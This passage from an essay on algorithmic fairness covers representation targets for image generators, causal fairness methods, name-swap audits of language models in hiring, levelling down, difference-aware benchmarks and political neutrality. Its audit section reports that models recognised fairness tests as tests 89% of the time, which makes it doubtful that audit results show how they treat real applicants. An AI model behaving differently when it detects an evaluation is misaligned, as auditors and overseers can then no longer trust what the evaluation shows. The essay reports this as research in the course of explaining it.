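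Not all of life's bias is unjust, however. Parents who read bedtime stories to their children may give them an advantage, and many people would see no injustice in that even if the habit were more common in some cultures than in others. Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them, would disagree. John Rawls's theory of justice accepts some inequalities that come from natural talent, provided social class does not shape them and the arrangement benefits the worst off as much as possible. Whether a gap needs correcting therefore depends on a theory of justice as well as the facts.

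This suggests a rule that Hertweck and colleagues consider but reject because of two counterexamples. Under the rule, a system should produce equal rates if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has separated them. For example, if one group has less money, its members may have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. Under the rule, an employer should then correct for their weaker CVs.

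In one hypothetical case, a painful congenital disorder would be equally likely in two groups if pollution did not raise the risk. Discrimination has forced mothers in one group to live near chemical factories, so more of their babies have the disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents it but causes monthly migraines. A perfectly accurate test would recommend the treatment more often for that group. Equalizing the rates would mean withholding the treatment from someone who needs it or giving it to someone who does not, which nobody could reasonably prefer. The system should therefore not erase the gap, even though it is plainly unjust.

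The other counterexample involves rescue drones after a flood. Sending them to the crowded city saves the most lives, but gives people in the suburbs perhaps a tenth of city residents' chance of rescue. If one group mostly lives in the suburbs, fairness seems to require more equal chances, even if nobody forced the group to live there. Hertweck and colleagues admit this case is less decisive, since saving more lives is also a moral reason, and they would accept a compromise.

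The pollution case also applies to invented patients. Teaching cases about the disorder should show more babies from the polluted area, even if the reason is unjust. A corrective target is easier to justify for pictures of software developers, because they aren't used to make diagnoses.

### The 40% calculation

Suppose women are 20% of developers, 30 points short of half. Suppose also that exclusion explains 20 of those points and that the other 10 reflect differences that would remain in a just society. The just share is then 20 + 20 = 40%. A system that shows 35% women falls 5 points short of that share, although 35% is far above women's current share of the workforce.

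If r is the real percentage and f is the fraction of the gap that exclusion explains, the just share is

J = r + f(50 − r)

| Part of the gap due to exclusion | Just share of women | A system that shows 35% women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15 points too high |
| One third | 30% | 5 points too high |
| Half | 35% | On target |
| Two thirds | 40% | 5 points too low |
| All | 50% | 15 points too low |

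The system should show more women if exclusion explains more than half of the gap, and fewer if it explains less. Two people who accept the same labour statistics will therefore disagree about which way to change the system if one attributes 40% of the gap to exclusion and the other attributes 60%.

The formula assumes that the just share lies between the real share and half, which may be wrong. In a just society women might like computing more than men do. The shares for different occupations also depend on one another, because a woman who becomes a developer does not become a nurse. Corrective shares worked out separately for several hundred occupations could easily require more women than there are.

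### Why people disagree about the cause

Part of the difficulty is that causes combine. Suppose equal numbers of girls and boys could become developers, but an obstacle at school halves the number of women who continue, and an obstacle at work halves it again. That leaves 25 women for every 100 men, so women are 20% of developers. Removing only the obstacle at work would raise their share to 33%, so that obstacle explains 13 points of the gap. But if the obstacle at school were already gone, removing the one at work would raise the share from 33% to 50%, so it would explain 17 points. A statement such as "exclusion explains 20 of the 30 points" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what else would change.

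People also disagree about what counts as exclusion. A girl who drops computing because she finds it dull has made a choice. If she finds it dull because everyone around her treats it as a subject for boys, a luck egalitarian would say the choice was partly made for her. Hertweck and colleagues find it improbable that groups of people with equal potential would make systematically different choices unless something outside their control was influencing them. This is a good reason to look for such an influence, but it doesn't show that every such influence is unjust, as the bedtime stories illustrate.

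Telling people about injustice may not resolve the question. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 participants, one about choosing job applicants to interview and one about releasing defendants on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that favoured members of historically marginalised groups over similar people, one that favoured privileged groups, or one that ignored group membership.

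Nearly everyone, in effect, approved of ignoring group membership and condemned favouring the privileged. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups as highly as the one that ignored groups, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, the split was between racial minorities and the racial majority. Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Some participants first read two paragraphs about historical discrimination in hiring or bail, but this made no difference to their ratings. A company that announced a 40% target with a short explanation should therefore not expect the explanation to persuade people who doubt its premise, although the two paragraphs were a weak intervention because they named no group, and the study concerned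 decisions rather than pictures.

### Estimating a world that does not exist

A group of researchers has tried to make the just world precise enough to compute with. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, define a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected traits such as gender or ethnicity have no causal effect, direct or indirect, on the outcome in question. For a lender, the method would work roughly as follows:

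1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. It might have an arrow from gender to income and another from income to repayment.
2. Identify everything that gender influences, including repayment itself.
3. Replace each of these values with an estimate of what it would have been without that influence.
4. Train and test the model on the adjusted values.

Common definitions of fairness usually conflict when groups differ, but *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) shows that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals both hold in the fictitious world. *Privilege Scores* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has access to this world, and that the methods best suited to approximating it require a causal graph. The graph is the approach's weak point, because any influence it omits will remain in the adjusted data.

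Taken literally, this definition implies that women would be about half of developers, not 40%, because they are about half of the population and gender would have no effect on who becomes a developer. By the same reasoning, each racial group's share of developers would match its share of the population, so Black people would be about 13% of American developers, not the 20% or 25% that a uniform target would give them. To get 40% women, someone has to decide that some effects of gender are acceptable. Bothmann and colleagues accept that societies must negotiate which effects they take responsibility for, and leave that decision to people outside machine learning.

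A defender of corrective targets can reply that a rough estimate is often enough. Someone who assumes that the just share is at most half, and is confident only that exclusion explains at least a third of the gap, can conclude that the target is between 30% and 50%. An engineer whose generator draws 5% women then knows to raise that share to at least 30%. The uncertainty matters once the share is between 30% and 50%, where an honest target would be a range.

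### Going beyond the just share

Showing the share a just society would have produced is different from deliberately exceeding it. Bothmann and colleagues similarly distinguish keeping a trait and its effects out of a decision from affirmative action, which counts the trait in a person's favour to reshape reality. If the just share of women is 40%, a generator that draws 40% women leaves out the effects of the exclusion, while raising the share to 60% is meant to counteract them.

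The argument for stopping at 40% is that people should not have to see themselves through the results of an exclusion they did not choose. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, argue that images and stories influence which futures people can imagine for themselves. They call it an aspirational harm when AI output distorts or narrows these possibilities. The just share presents computing to girls as a career as open to them as it ought to be. The reason for raising women's share no longer applies above 40%, so the target stops there.

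Some argue for going further, on the grounds that ending an injustice does not undo it. Suppose a child has seen 100 pictures of developers, 10 of them showing women. If 40 of the next 100 show women, women will make up 25% of the total. To bring the total to 40%, 70 of the next 100 would have to show women. Davis, Williams and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic reparation*, criticise ordinary fairness methods for an "algorithmic idealism" that cannot deal with inequalities built into the structure of society. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, propose basing algorithmic ethics on repair and redress instead of fairness.

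In hiring, the usual objection to such remedies is that a particular man loses a job because of a wrong he did not commit. This objection is weak for pictures, because no man loses anything comparable when a generator draws fewer men. But no woman gets a job from it either, so the remedy can work only by changing what viewers believe or want. If it doesn't change either, the argument for exceeding the just share fails, though showing 40% may still be justified as a matter of respect.

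A remedy also needs a defined size and end point. A vague request for diversity specifies neither, and Raza and colleagues found that some image generators overcorrect in response. If the just share of women stayed at 40% while the real share rose from 20% to 40%, the reason for showing more than 40% would gradually weaken, and someone would have to keep lowering the target.

### Whether an ideal tells anyone what to do

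Some political philosophers begin by describing a perfectly just society and then judge the real one by its distance from that ideal. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most work on fair algorithms does this on a small scale and makes the same mistakes. Their central point is that moving one feature of an unjust world closer to the ideal may not make that world more just. They take an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Even if a just society would pay no attention to race, requiring institutions to ignore race now would block policies designed to repair the effects of past racism.

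Ideal patterns can also hide the causes of a gap. White students outnumber Black students in American higher education after a long history of discrimination against Black people. East Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students despite a history of discrimination against Asians. Both facts violate equal representation, and a method that measures only the size of a gap cannot distinguish them. This criticism is stronger against uniform targets than against corrective ones, since nobody can calculate a corrective share without asking why the gap exists. However, the engineer receives only the resulting number, such as 40%, and cannot tell from it whether schools, employers or workplaces were at fault.

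Equalising overall rates can harm some women, as a case from graduate admissions in computer science shows. The method had to admit women and men at equal rates without using applicants' gender, so it relied on clues such as their field. It favoured applicants in human–computer interaction, which more women choose, and penalised those in machine learning, where most applicants were men. The overall rates became equal, but the women who benefited were in fields that already had many women, while women in the most male-dominated fields were worse off than before. Fazelpour and Lipton add that this gives future applicants a reason to stay in fields where women are already common. An image generator could make the same mistake if it reached 40% women by showing them as web designers while still showing systems programmers as men.

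The ideal also does not specify who should act. An image company did not steer girls away from computing, and Fazelpour and Lipton note that measures of disparity do not establish what the current decision-maker is responsible for. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), a conference handout, argues that engineers who build predictive models have duties of justice beyond accuracy but should be wary of trying to implement a just society by technical means. By analogy, an image company would be responsible for the pictures it makes but not for the labour market.

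The best reply to this critique comes from Fazelpour and Lipton themselves, who would keep ideals but treat each one as a hypothesis about how to solve a known problem, and revise it if it doesn't help. A company could adopt the 40% figure on those terms by naming the complaint it is responding to, for example that girls rarely see women in the job, and changing or dropping the figure if the pictures didn't help. *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, by Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, goes further and proposes judging the whole path a society takes after an intervention, including how well it withstands surprises, instead of only the state it aims for.

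Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) offer another reply in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* Since no real system meets an ideal exactly, they propose asking which groups bear the shortfall. Suppose a generator misses its corrective targets by 5 points in every occupation. If the errors go in both directions at random, the generator is merely inaccurate. If it always shows too few women in well-paid jobs and too many in badly paid ones, the errors form a pattern that someone can object to, even though they are the same size and women's overall share may be exactly right.

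Supporters might also hope that the system will help bring about the ideal. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) shows mathematically that a policymaker whose decisions change the population can sometimes remove existing inequalities, and can then satisfy definitions of fairness that otherwise conflict. To do this, the policymaker needs enough control over how the groups change and knowledge of the policy's long-term effects. A college that decides whom to train may have some of this control and knowledge, but a company that makes pictures has very little.

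### Pictures that hide the injustice

Images of a fair world can also make the real one look fair. If a generator draws women as 40% of people working in computing, viewers may conclude that nothing keeps women out of the field, and support for removing the obstacles may fall. The target then makes the exclusion that justified it harder to see. Advocates of corrective targets have particular reason to worry about this, because they care about the injustice as well as the images.

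It is hard to predict how serious this problem would be. Fazelpour and Magnani point to research in which the balance of groups in AI output did not reliably predict its effect on people's beliefs, because the effect also depended on who the viewers were and what they already thought. That finding equally weakens the fear that 40% will mislead people and the hope that it will inspire them.

Matching the real workforce does not reveal the injustice either. A hundred pictures of developers that include 20 women show that women are rare in the field but not why, and a viewer could just as easily conclude that women dislike computing. If the user wants to show the exclusion itself, as in an article about women leaving the industry or a picture of a 1950s office, a corrective share would misrepresent it. In other cases, a company could show 40% women without misleading viewers by giving the real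 figure of 20% in a caption, although people who copy a picture often leave out the caption.

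## Treating groups alike without fixing their shares

A company that does not want to defend showing 20%, 40% or 50% women in its pictures of developers can aim for symmetry instead. Symmetry means that changing only the group named in a request should not change the treatment. If a user asks a chatbot for career advice for a female developer and then for a male developer with the same record, the advice should be equally good and equally ambitious, regardless of how many women are in the profession.

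In Kelly's wording, quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, symmetry means that we "treat like cases alike, for some contextually relevant respect of likeness". The requirement depends heavily on which likenesses count as relevant. The reviewer points out that a basketball team is not biased for hiring better players over worse ones. Everyone agrees that skill is relevant to that choice, but people often disagree about what is relevant in other cases.

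The American life insurers who cited mortality figures to justify paying Black customers less could have claimed to follow the rule. If a group's death rate is a relevant difference, a Black customer and a white customer of the same age were not alike. The activists who demanded equal treatment as a right thought group death rates were irrelevant. Both sides could accept the rule, so it could not be used to settle their disagreement.

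Once someone has listed the relevant features, symmetry has testable consequences, so it is not an empty requirement. Engineers have turned it into conditions on word vectors, decisions and the internal workings of models.

### Equal distance from each group

For word vectors, symmetry means that a word should be equally close to every group. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, give an exact condition. For each group i, a researcher chooses a set of words Aᵢ, such as "she", "female" and "woman", with matching words for the other groups. The association of a word t with the group is its average cosine similarity to those words, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

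s(t, Aᵢ) = (1/|Aᵢ|) Σ cos(t, a), summed over the words a in Aᵢ

The word is unbiased only if s(t, Aᵢ) = s(t, Aⱼ) for every pair of groups. A list of words is unbiased only if every word on it is, so a female lean in "nurse" cannot make up for a male lean in "engineer".

The condition applies only to words that someone has judged to be neutral, since the formula cannot distinguish them from other words. "Aunt" should be closer to the words for women, while Schröder and colleagues think "nurse" should not be.

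Two well-known bias scores can be zero even when the condition fails. The Word Embedding Association Test compares the average leans of two lists of words. Suppose one list is "engineer" and "nurse", the other is "pilot" and "librarian", and the leans towards men in each list are 0.2 and −0.2. Both averages are zero, so the score is zero, although none of the four words is equally close to women and men. Direct Bias measures how closely words align with a single gender direction, estimated from pairs such as "he" and "she". If the estimate reflects some other way in which those words vary, the score can be zero despite a strong gender lean.

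### Swapping the name

The usual test for decisions is to submit the same application twice, changing only the name or pronoun. Economists have long sent such pairs to employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave them to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026.

The researchers used about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model played the role of a hiring manager, saw one profile at a time, and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. Each was tested on 24,024 pairs.

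GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those gaps could be chance given how many models Gao and colleagues tested. In a similar test for gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and ten of the twelve other models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

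Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. Someone with a corrective target might welcome a small advantage for Black applicants, but a symmetry target rules it out.

The gap can also hide a lot of unequal treatment. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3.0 points. A strict reading of symmetry forbids every one of them, because an applicant who loses an interview over a name isn't helped when someone else gains one. Some of the differences may come from the particular names rather than race.

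Swapping the group on a CV can also change the salary a model estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions than for the female ones, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

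However, the female versions also contained words such as "empathetic", and the male versions contained words such as "decisive", because people often describe women and men that way. Keita and colleagues then used the same descriptions in both versions of 300 CVs and changed only the name, title and pronouns. They tested four models, and the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of the eight combinations of model and role. Where these details had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Whether the rest is a failure of symmetry depends on whether "empathetic" and "decisive" are relevant differences between applicants. The title also signals more than gender, since "Mrs." reveals that a woman is married but "Mr." doesn't reveal whether a man is.

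Models may also identify a fairness test as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference, although the study could have missed small ones, especially in rankings of borrowers and patients. When four identical profiles appeared side by side under names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

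Equal ranks for identical profiles are therefore weak evidence of how a model treats real applicants, who are never identical. When Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the profiles, candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places higher, an advantage at least comparable to any effect of race. Position in a list is irrelevant to merit, so this advantage is also a failure of symmetry, but it does not disadvantage any group if the order is random.

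### Removing the group from the model

Engineers can also try to remove information about group membership from the numbers a model computes with, so that the model can't use it to discriminate. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, aim to make the groups' distributions of features indistinguishable. A weaker standard equalises only the groups' averages, which stops a linear classifier from telling the groups apart, but a more complex one may still be able to.

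Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a method of this kind to language models that screen job applicants. At each layer of the model, it works roughly as follows:

1. Average the model's internal activity over texts about one group, such as men, and over matching texts about another, such as women.
2. Take the difference between the averages as the direction in which gender varies.
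3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model runs, move its activity to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest alone.

In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate had kept the models' interview rates nearly equal across groups. The instruction stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Editing the open models' internal activity cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1.

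The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. Deleting the applicant's name from a CV would not have removed that clue. The edit slightly reduced general ability, by at most 3.7% on a standard test of knowledge.

Symmetry does not require the midpoint used in step 3. Moving everyone to the average for men would satisfy it and hide gender just as well, but the model would then handle every applicant as it handles men.

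### When symmetry becomes equal shares

A request for "a software developer" names no group that could be swapped for another, so symmetry between requests does not determine how many of the pictures show women. Symmetry determines that share only if it also applies to the output, meaning that the mix of people must stay the same when the groups exchange labels.

Suppose there are k groups with shares p₁ to pₖ. Exchanging the labels of groups i and j gives group i the share pⱼ and group j the share pᵢ, so the distribution stays the same only if pᵢ = pⱼ. If it must stay the same for every pair, all the shares are equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/k. For example, exchanging the labels in a set of 20 women and 80 men gives 80 women and 20 men, and a set of 100 women and men stays the same only if it has 50 of each.

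Full symmetry is therefore equivalent to the uniform target, and it depends just as much on the list of groups. The condition on word vectors also implies equal shares. In Bommasani and Liang's calculation, a word that is equally close to every group has equal shares, so an engineer who makes "programmer" equidistant from women and men has in effect chosen a 50% share for each.

A defender of symmetry can avoid this result by allowing only some groups to be exchanged. If East Asians and South Asians are interchangeable with each other but not with Black people, the two Asian groups must have equal shares, but their share relative to Black people is not fixed. In general, symmetry requires equal shares only within each set of interchangeable groups, which fits the proposal to nest racial categories.

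Likewise, someone who wants pictures of developers to match the workforce will refuse to treat women and men as interchangeable, because far fewer women are developers. An advocate of equal shares will reply that this difference is irrelevant to how pictures should show women and men, so the two are left with the same disagreement they had before symmetry was introduced.

### Equal at 60%, 50% or 40%

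Treating people alike can mean treating them equally badly. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of the American football coach Vince Lombardi, who, according to one of his players, treated everyone on the team the same, like dogs. The reviewer thinks that Lombardi was unbiased but that this does not make his conduct acceptable.

Suppose a system accepts 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. The usual measure of unfairness is the difference between the acceptance rates, here 20 points. Requiring equal rates removes the difference but, again, doesn't determine what the common rate is.

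| Rate for both groups | Women who gain a place | Men who lose a place | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 | 80 |

All three outcomes are equally symmetric. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) note in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that accepting everyone or no one would be symmetric too. The number of places can determine the common rate. If there are exactly 100 places, only 50% is possible. With 300 men and 100 women at the original rates, the system accepts 180 + 40 = 220 of 400 people, so keeping the total fixed means a common rate of 55%. That figure depends on the size of the groups and the number of places, not on fairness.

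Many benefits are not limited to a fixed number of people. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can flag more of the borderline Black patients for check-ups, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. At some point they can't accept more false alarms, and a gap remains. They can still close it by missing more cancers among white patients, which is called levelling down because it makes one group worse off without helping the other.

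Few engineers would do this on purpose, but standard methods tend to do it anyway. They search for the most accurate system that satisfies equality. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least where the system was unsure, and both groups have such cases. The most accurate solution is therefore usually to raise the worse-off group's rate a little and lower the better-off group's rate a little. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. The usual reports don't show it because they give only the gap between the groups, not each group's rate.

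Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group rather than requiring equal rates. Lowering one group's rate then does not by itself help meet the requirement. On census income data, this raised women's rate to the men's level without lowering the men's, but with a greater loss of accuracy. A minimum is not purely symmetric, because groups' rates may differ above it and someone has to justify where it is set.

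Levelling down can sometimes be justified. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences altogether while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute. It did this to support same-sex couples, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to them. Making a cancer test worse for white patients has no comparable purpose, unless the developer does it to stop a hospital from using the test until it works for everyone.

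The quality of a generator's pictures can fall for every group, unlike the groups' shares of the pictures, which must add up to 100%. A generator that draws dark-skinned faces badly could achieve equal quality by drawing light-skinned faces just as badly. A chatbot that writes jokes about men but refuses to write them about women could become symmetric by refusing both. A company that adopts symmetry therefore needs a standard of quality as well.

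### Differences worth recognising

Symmetry can also make a system ignore differences that matter. The United States has drafted men into its armed forces but not women, so a chatbot that gives the same answer about the draft for men and women is wrong about one group. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that research on fairness has come to treat every distinction between groups as a fault. They reviewed 37 sets of test questions for language models and judged that 32 rested on this view.

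They distinguish three kinds of test:

- **Descriptive** tests concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation.
- **Normative** tests concern values, such as whether an employer should make an effort to recruit more Black management analysts.
- **Correlation** tests measure associations, such as the jobs a model supplies after "The woman worked as", without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

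They then wrote four descriptive and four normative benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. One question is whether a synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which American law allows.

Each model gets two scores. DiffAware is the share of the 1,000 questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware shows whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. If A is the number of correct distinctions and W is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups it should treat the same, then

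DiffAware = A/1,000 and CtxtAware = A/(A + W)

A model that makes 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones scores 0.60 on the first measure and 0.75 (600/800) on the second. Guessing scores about 0.33 on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores.

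They also added four common debiasing prompts to the questions for three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, and fell most on the normative benchmarks. The exception was a benchmark about religious persecution and asylum, perhaps because the models treated denying asylum to both groups as biased. The prompts also made some correct factual answers wrong. After a request to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither gender was.

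One of the four prompts stated that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic, so a lower score partly reflects the model following that instruction. Another requested only an answer that was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes, and a user who writes that still expects the model to get labour statistics right.

### Unlike cases and general rules

A defender of symmetry can reply that the rule requires treating people the same only when they are alike in relevant respects, and that these cases are not alike.

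This reply seems sufficient for questions of fact. A model that reports that women are overrepresented in one occupation and men in another applies the same standard of accuracy to both. It can also describe the military draft correctly without implying that the draft is fair. The synagogue example fits too, if the employer's religion is swapped along with the applicant's. American law lets a Presbyterian church prefer Presbyterians when hiring, just as it lets a synagogue prefer Jewish applicants.

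Questions of value are harder. One of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks is based on the view that a harmful assumption does more damage when it matches a stereotype. On this view, assuming that a wheelchair user failed to follow a discussion does more harm than assuming the same of a man with a briefcase. A defender of symmetry can count the stereotype as a relevant difference between the two cases. But if defenders can add a relevant difference whenever the answer looks wrong, they can make symmetry compatible with any answer.

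To prevent this, the defender could require the difference to follow from a general rule that names no group. This would exclude "An insult does more harm when its target is disabled," which names a group, but allow "An insult does more harm when it repeats a common stereotype about its target," which could protect anyone.

The correct answers in the affirmative action benchmark support extra efforts for a minority whose share of a well-paid occupation is less than three-quarters of its share of the workforce. A general rule would support the same efforts for any group in that position. Wang and colleagues left out questions about affirmative action for groups that are not marginalised because they considered those questions more controversial. A model could therefore score well either by following the general rule or by always favouring minorities in well-paid jobs, and readers could not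 tell which from its score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people with other values may reject a normative benchmark, and they do not recommend averaging scores across the eight benchmarks.

Telling models to recognise differences does not solve the problem either. When Wang and colleagues told models that fair treatment does not mean the same treatment, DiffAware rose on the normative benchmarks, but CtxtAware generally fell. The models drew more distinctions, including many they should not have drawn. This supports the defender's view that someone must decide which differences are relevant before asking for either more equal or less equal treatment.

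Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten models first decide whether the situation justified treating the groups differently, and then answer the question. On the four normative benchmarks, this gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues infer that models often can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. DiffAware has no penalty for unwarranted distinctions, so the count alone does not show that the models drew only the right ones. Giving the models the correct answer to the first step did not always improve their answers in the second.

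The scores also depend on the prompt's wording. According to *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompts. A single score for a model on this topic is therefore nearly meaningless.

The defender's reply can also guide training. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a 2026 study from Meta, Demir, Shen and colleagues collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Using a policy they had developed with experts, they labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer must contain. They trained the model to answer both prompts equally well only where it does not. They compared the answers by quality scores from another model, so a different name or pronoun did not count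 against an answer.

The simplest form of their penalty is ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average quality scores of the answers to the two prompts. By itself, it rewards making the better answers worse as much as making the worse ones better, which is levelling down again. Training also includes the usual reward for good answers, which pushes both averages up. Demir and colleagues report that the differences between groups shrank, overall quality held up, and the model still adapted its answers when race or gender was relevant.

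The labels serve the same purpose as Kelly's word "relevant", so this method can be only as fair as the policy behind them. It also works only when the prompt mentions a group. A request for "a software developer" mentions none, and Wang and colleagues wrote no benchmark for such cases because they thought them too underspecified to have a correct answer. They suggest letting the user decide, as Google's translation service does with the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor". The Turkish pronoun has no gender, so the service offers both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor", regardless of the share of women among Turkish doctors.

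## Neutrality and the baseline it assumes

Judging whether a system favours a side requires a baseline, an idea of what favouring nobody would look like, and people can disagree about the baseline as much as about any target. A company might hope to avoid choosing a target by staying neutral on every contested matter, as Google's translation service does with the Turkish doctor, but it would still need to choose a baseline.

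### Intention, procedure and effect

Neutral intentions and a neutral procedure can still have an unequal effect. Suppose a company makes its chatbot refuse all questions about candidates in the month before a local election. The intention is neutral because the designers do not want to favor any candidate, and the procedure is neutral because the same rule applies to all of them. But most voters already know the sitting mayor and have never heard of her challenger, so the refusals hurt him more. To make the effect neutral, the chatbot would have to tell voters more about him than about her, and the procedure would no longer be neutral.

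Neutrality of effect is also hard to define. It cannot mean leaving everyone's opinions as they were, because accurate information changes minds. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that a machine trained not to affect people's beliefs would lie to keep them from changing their minds.

### The case for staying out of disputes

The case for neutrality is strongest for a system that many people use. A newspaper columnist who supports a party is one voice among many, and readers know what to expect. A chatbot answers millions of people in private, and some of them rely on it to summarise the arguments they would need to notice its slant. If it changed the votes of 1% of 50 million voters in the same direction, it would move 500,000 votes, and it might do so without giving any answer that looked like campaigning.

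Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept much of the case for neutrality, despite titling their paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that neutrality respects people's freedom to decide for themselves, and that it suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure who is right. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adds that a model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to help users form their own judgements.

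The case for neutrality does not assume that all views are equally good. A librarian can have firm opinions about abortion and still think it is not her job to settle the matter for borrowers. People who would welcome a chatbot that leans towards their party also have a selfish reason to prefer a neutral one, since its next owner could make it lean towards the other party.

Fisher and colleagues also list drawbacks of neutrality. Many people prefer a model that shares their views, and companies have a right to free speech. Presenting every viewpoint can overwhelm the reader. The most serious drawback is that some political views may rest on worse information than others, so a model that treats them equally can pass on falsehoods.

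### Sunstein on the status quo

A common way to be neutral is to leave things as they are. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised this baseline in a 1987 article, "Lochner's Legacy", named after a 1905 U.S. Supreme Court decision. In that case, the Court voted five to four to strike down a New York law that banned bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week, ruling that it violated the liberty of contract (Reason, *Lochner and Liberty*).

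According to Bernstein's (2003) summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Sunstein thought the Lochner-era judges' main error was treating the market as part of nature, when it depended on the common law, the judge-made rules of property and contract. The judges then used the market as the baseline, so leaving its results alone counted as neutral, and a law that redistributed wealth or power counted as taking sides. Other critics often say instead that the judges were too ready to overrule a legislature.

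The general argument has three premises:

1. Law helped to produce the existing distribution of wealth and power. The rules of property and contract determined what a baker and his employer each owned, and so how long each could hold out in a dispute over hours.
2. In doing so, the law took sides, because it enforced some people's claims and not others'.
3. Leaving a distribution alone is neutral only if whatever produced it was neutral.

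It follows that a decision is not neutral merely because it leaves the existing distribution alone.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. A judge who had no part in making the old rules might say that neutrality concerns only what she does now. She could add that people have planned their lives around those rules and that every change has drawbacks. These are good reasons to be cautious, but they are reasons to prefer the status quo, so someone who relies on them is no longer claiming to have no preference.

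The same argument applies to a company that says its image generator "just reflects the data". People helped produce the shares in that data by choosing whom to hire, whom to photograph and which pictures to post online, and some of those choices favoured men. So a generator that draws 95 men among a hundred developers is not neutral merely because no engineer adjusted the number. In the 1880s, a century before Sunstein, activists made much the same point when they told American life insurers that slavery had shaped the companies' mortality figures.

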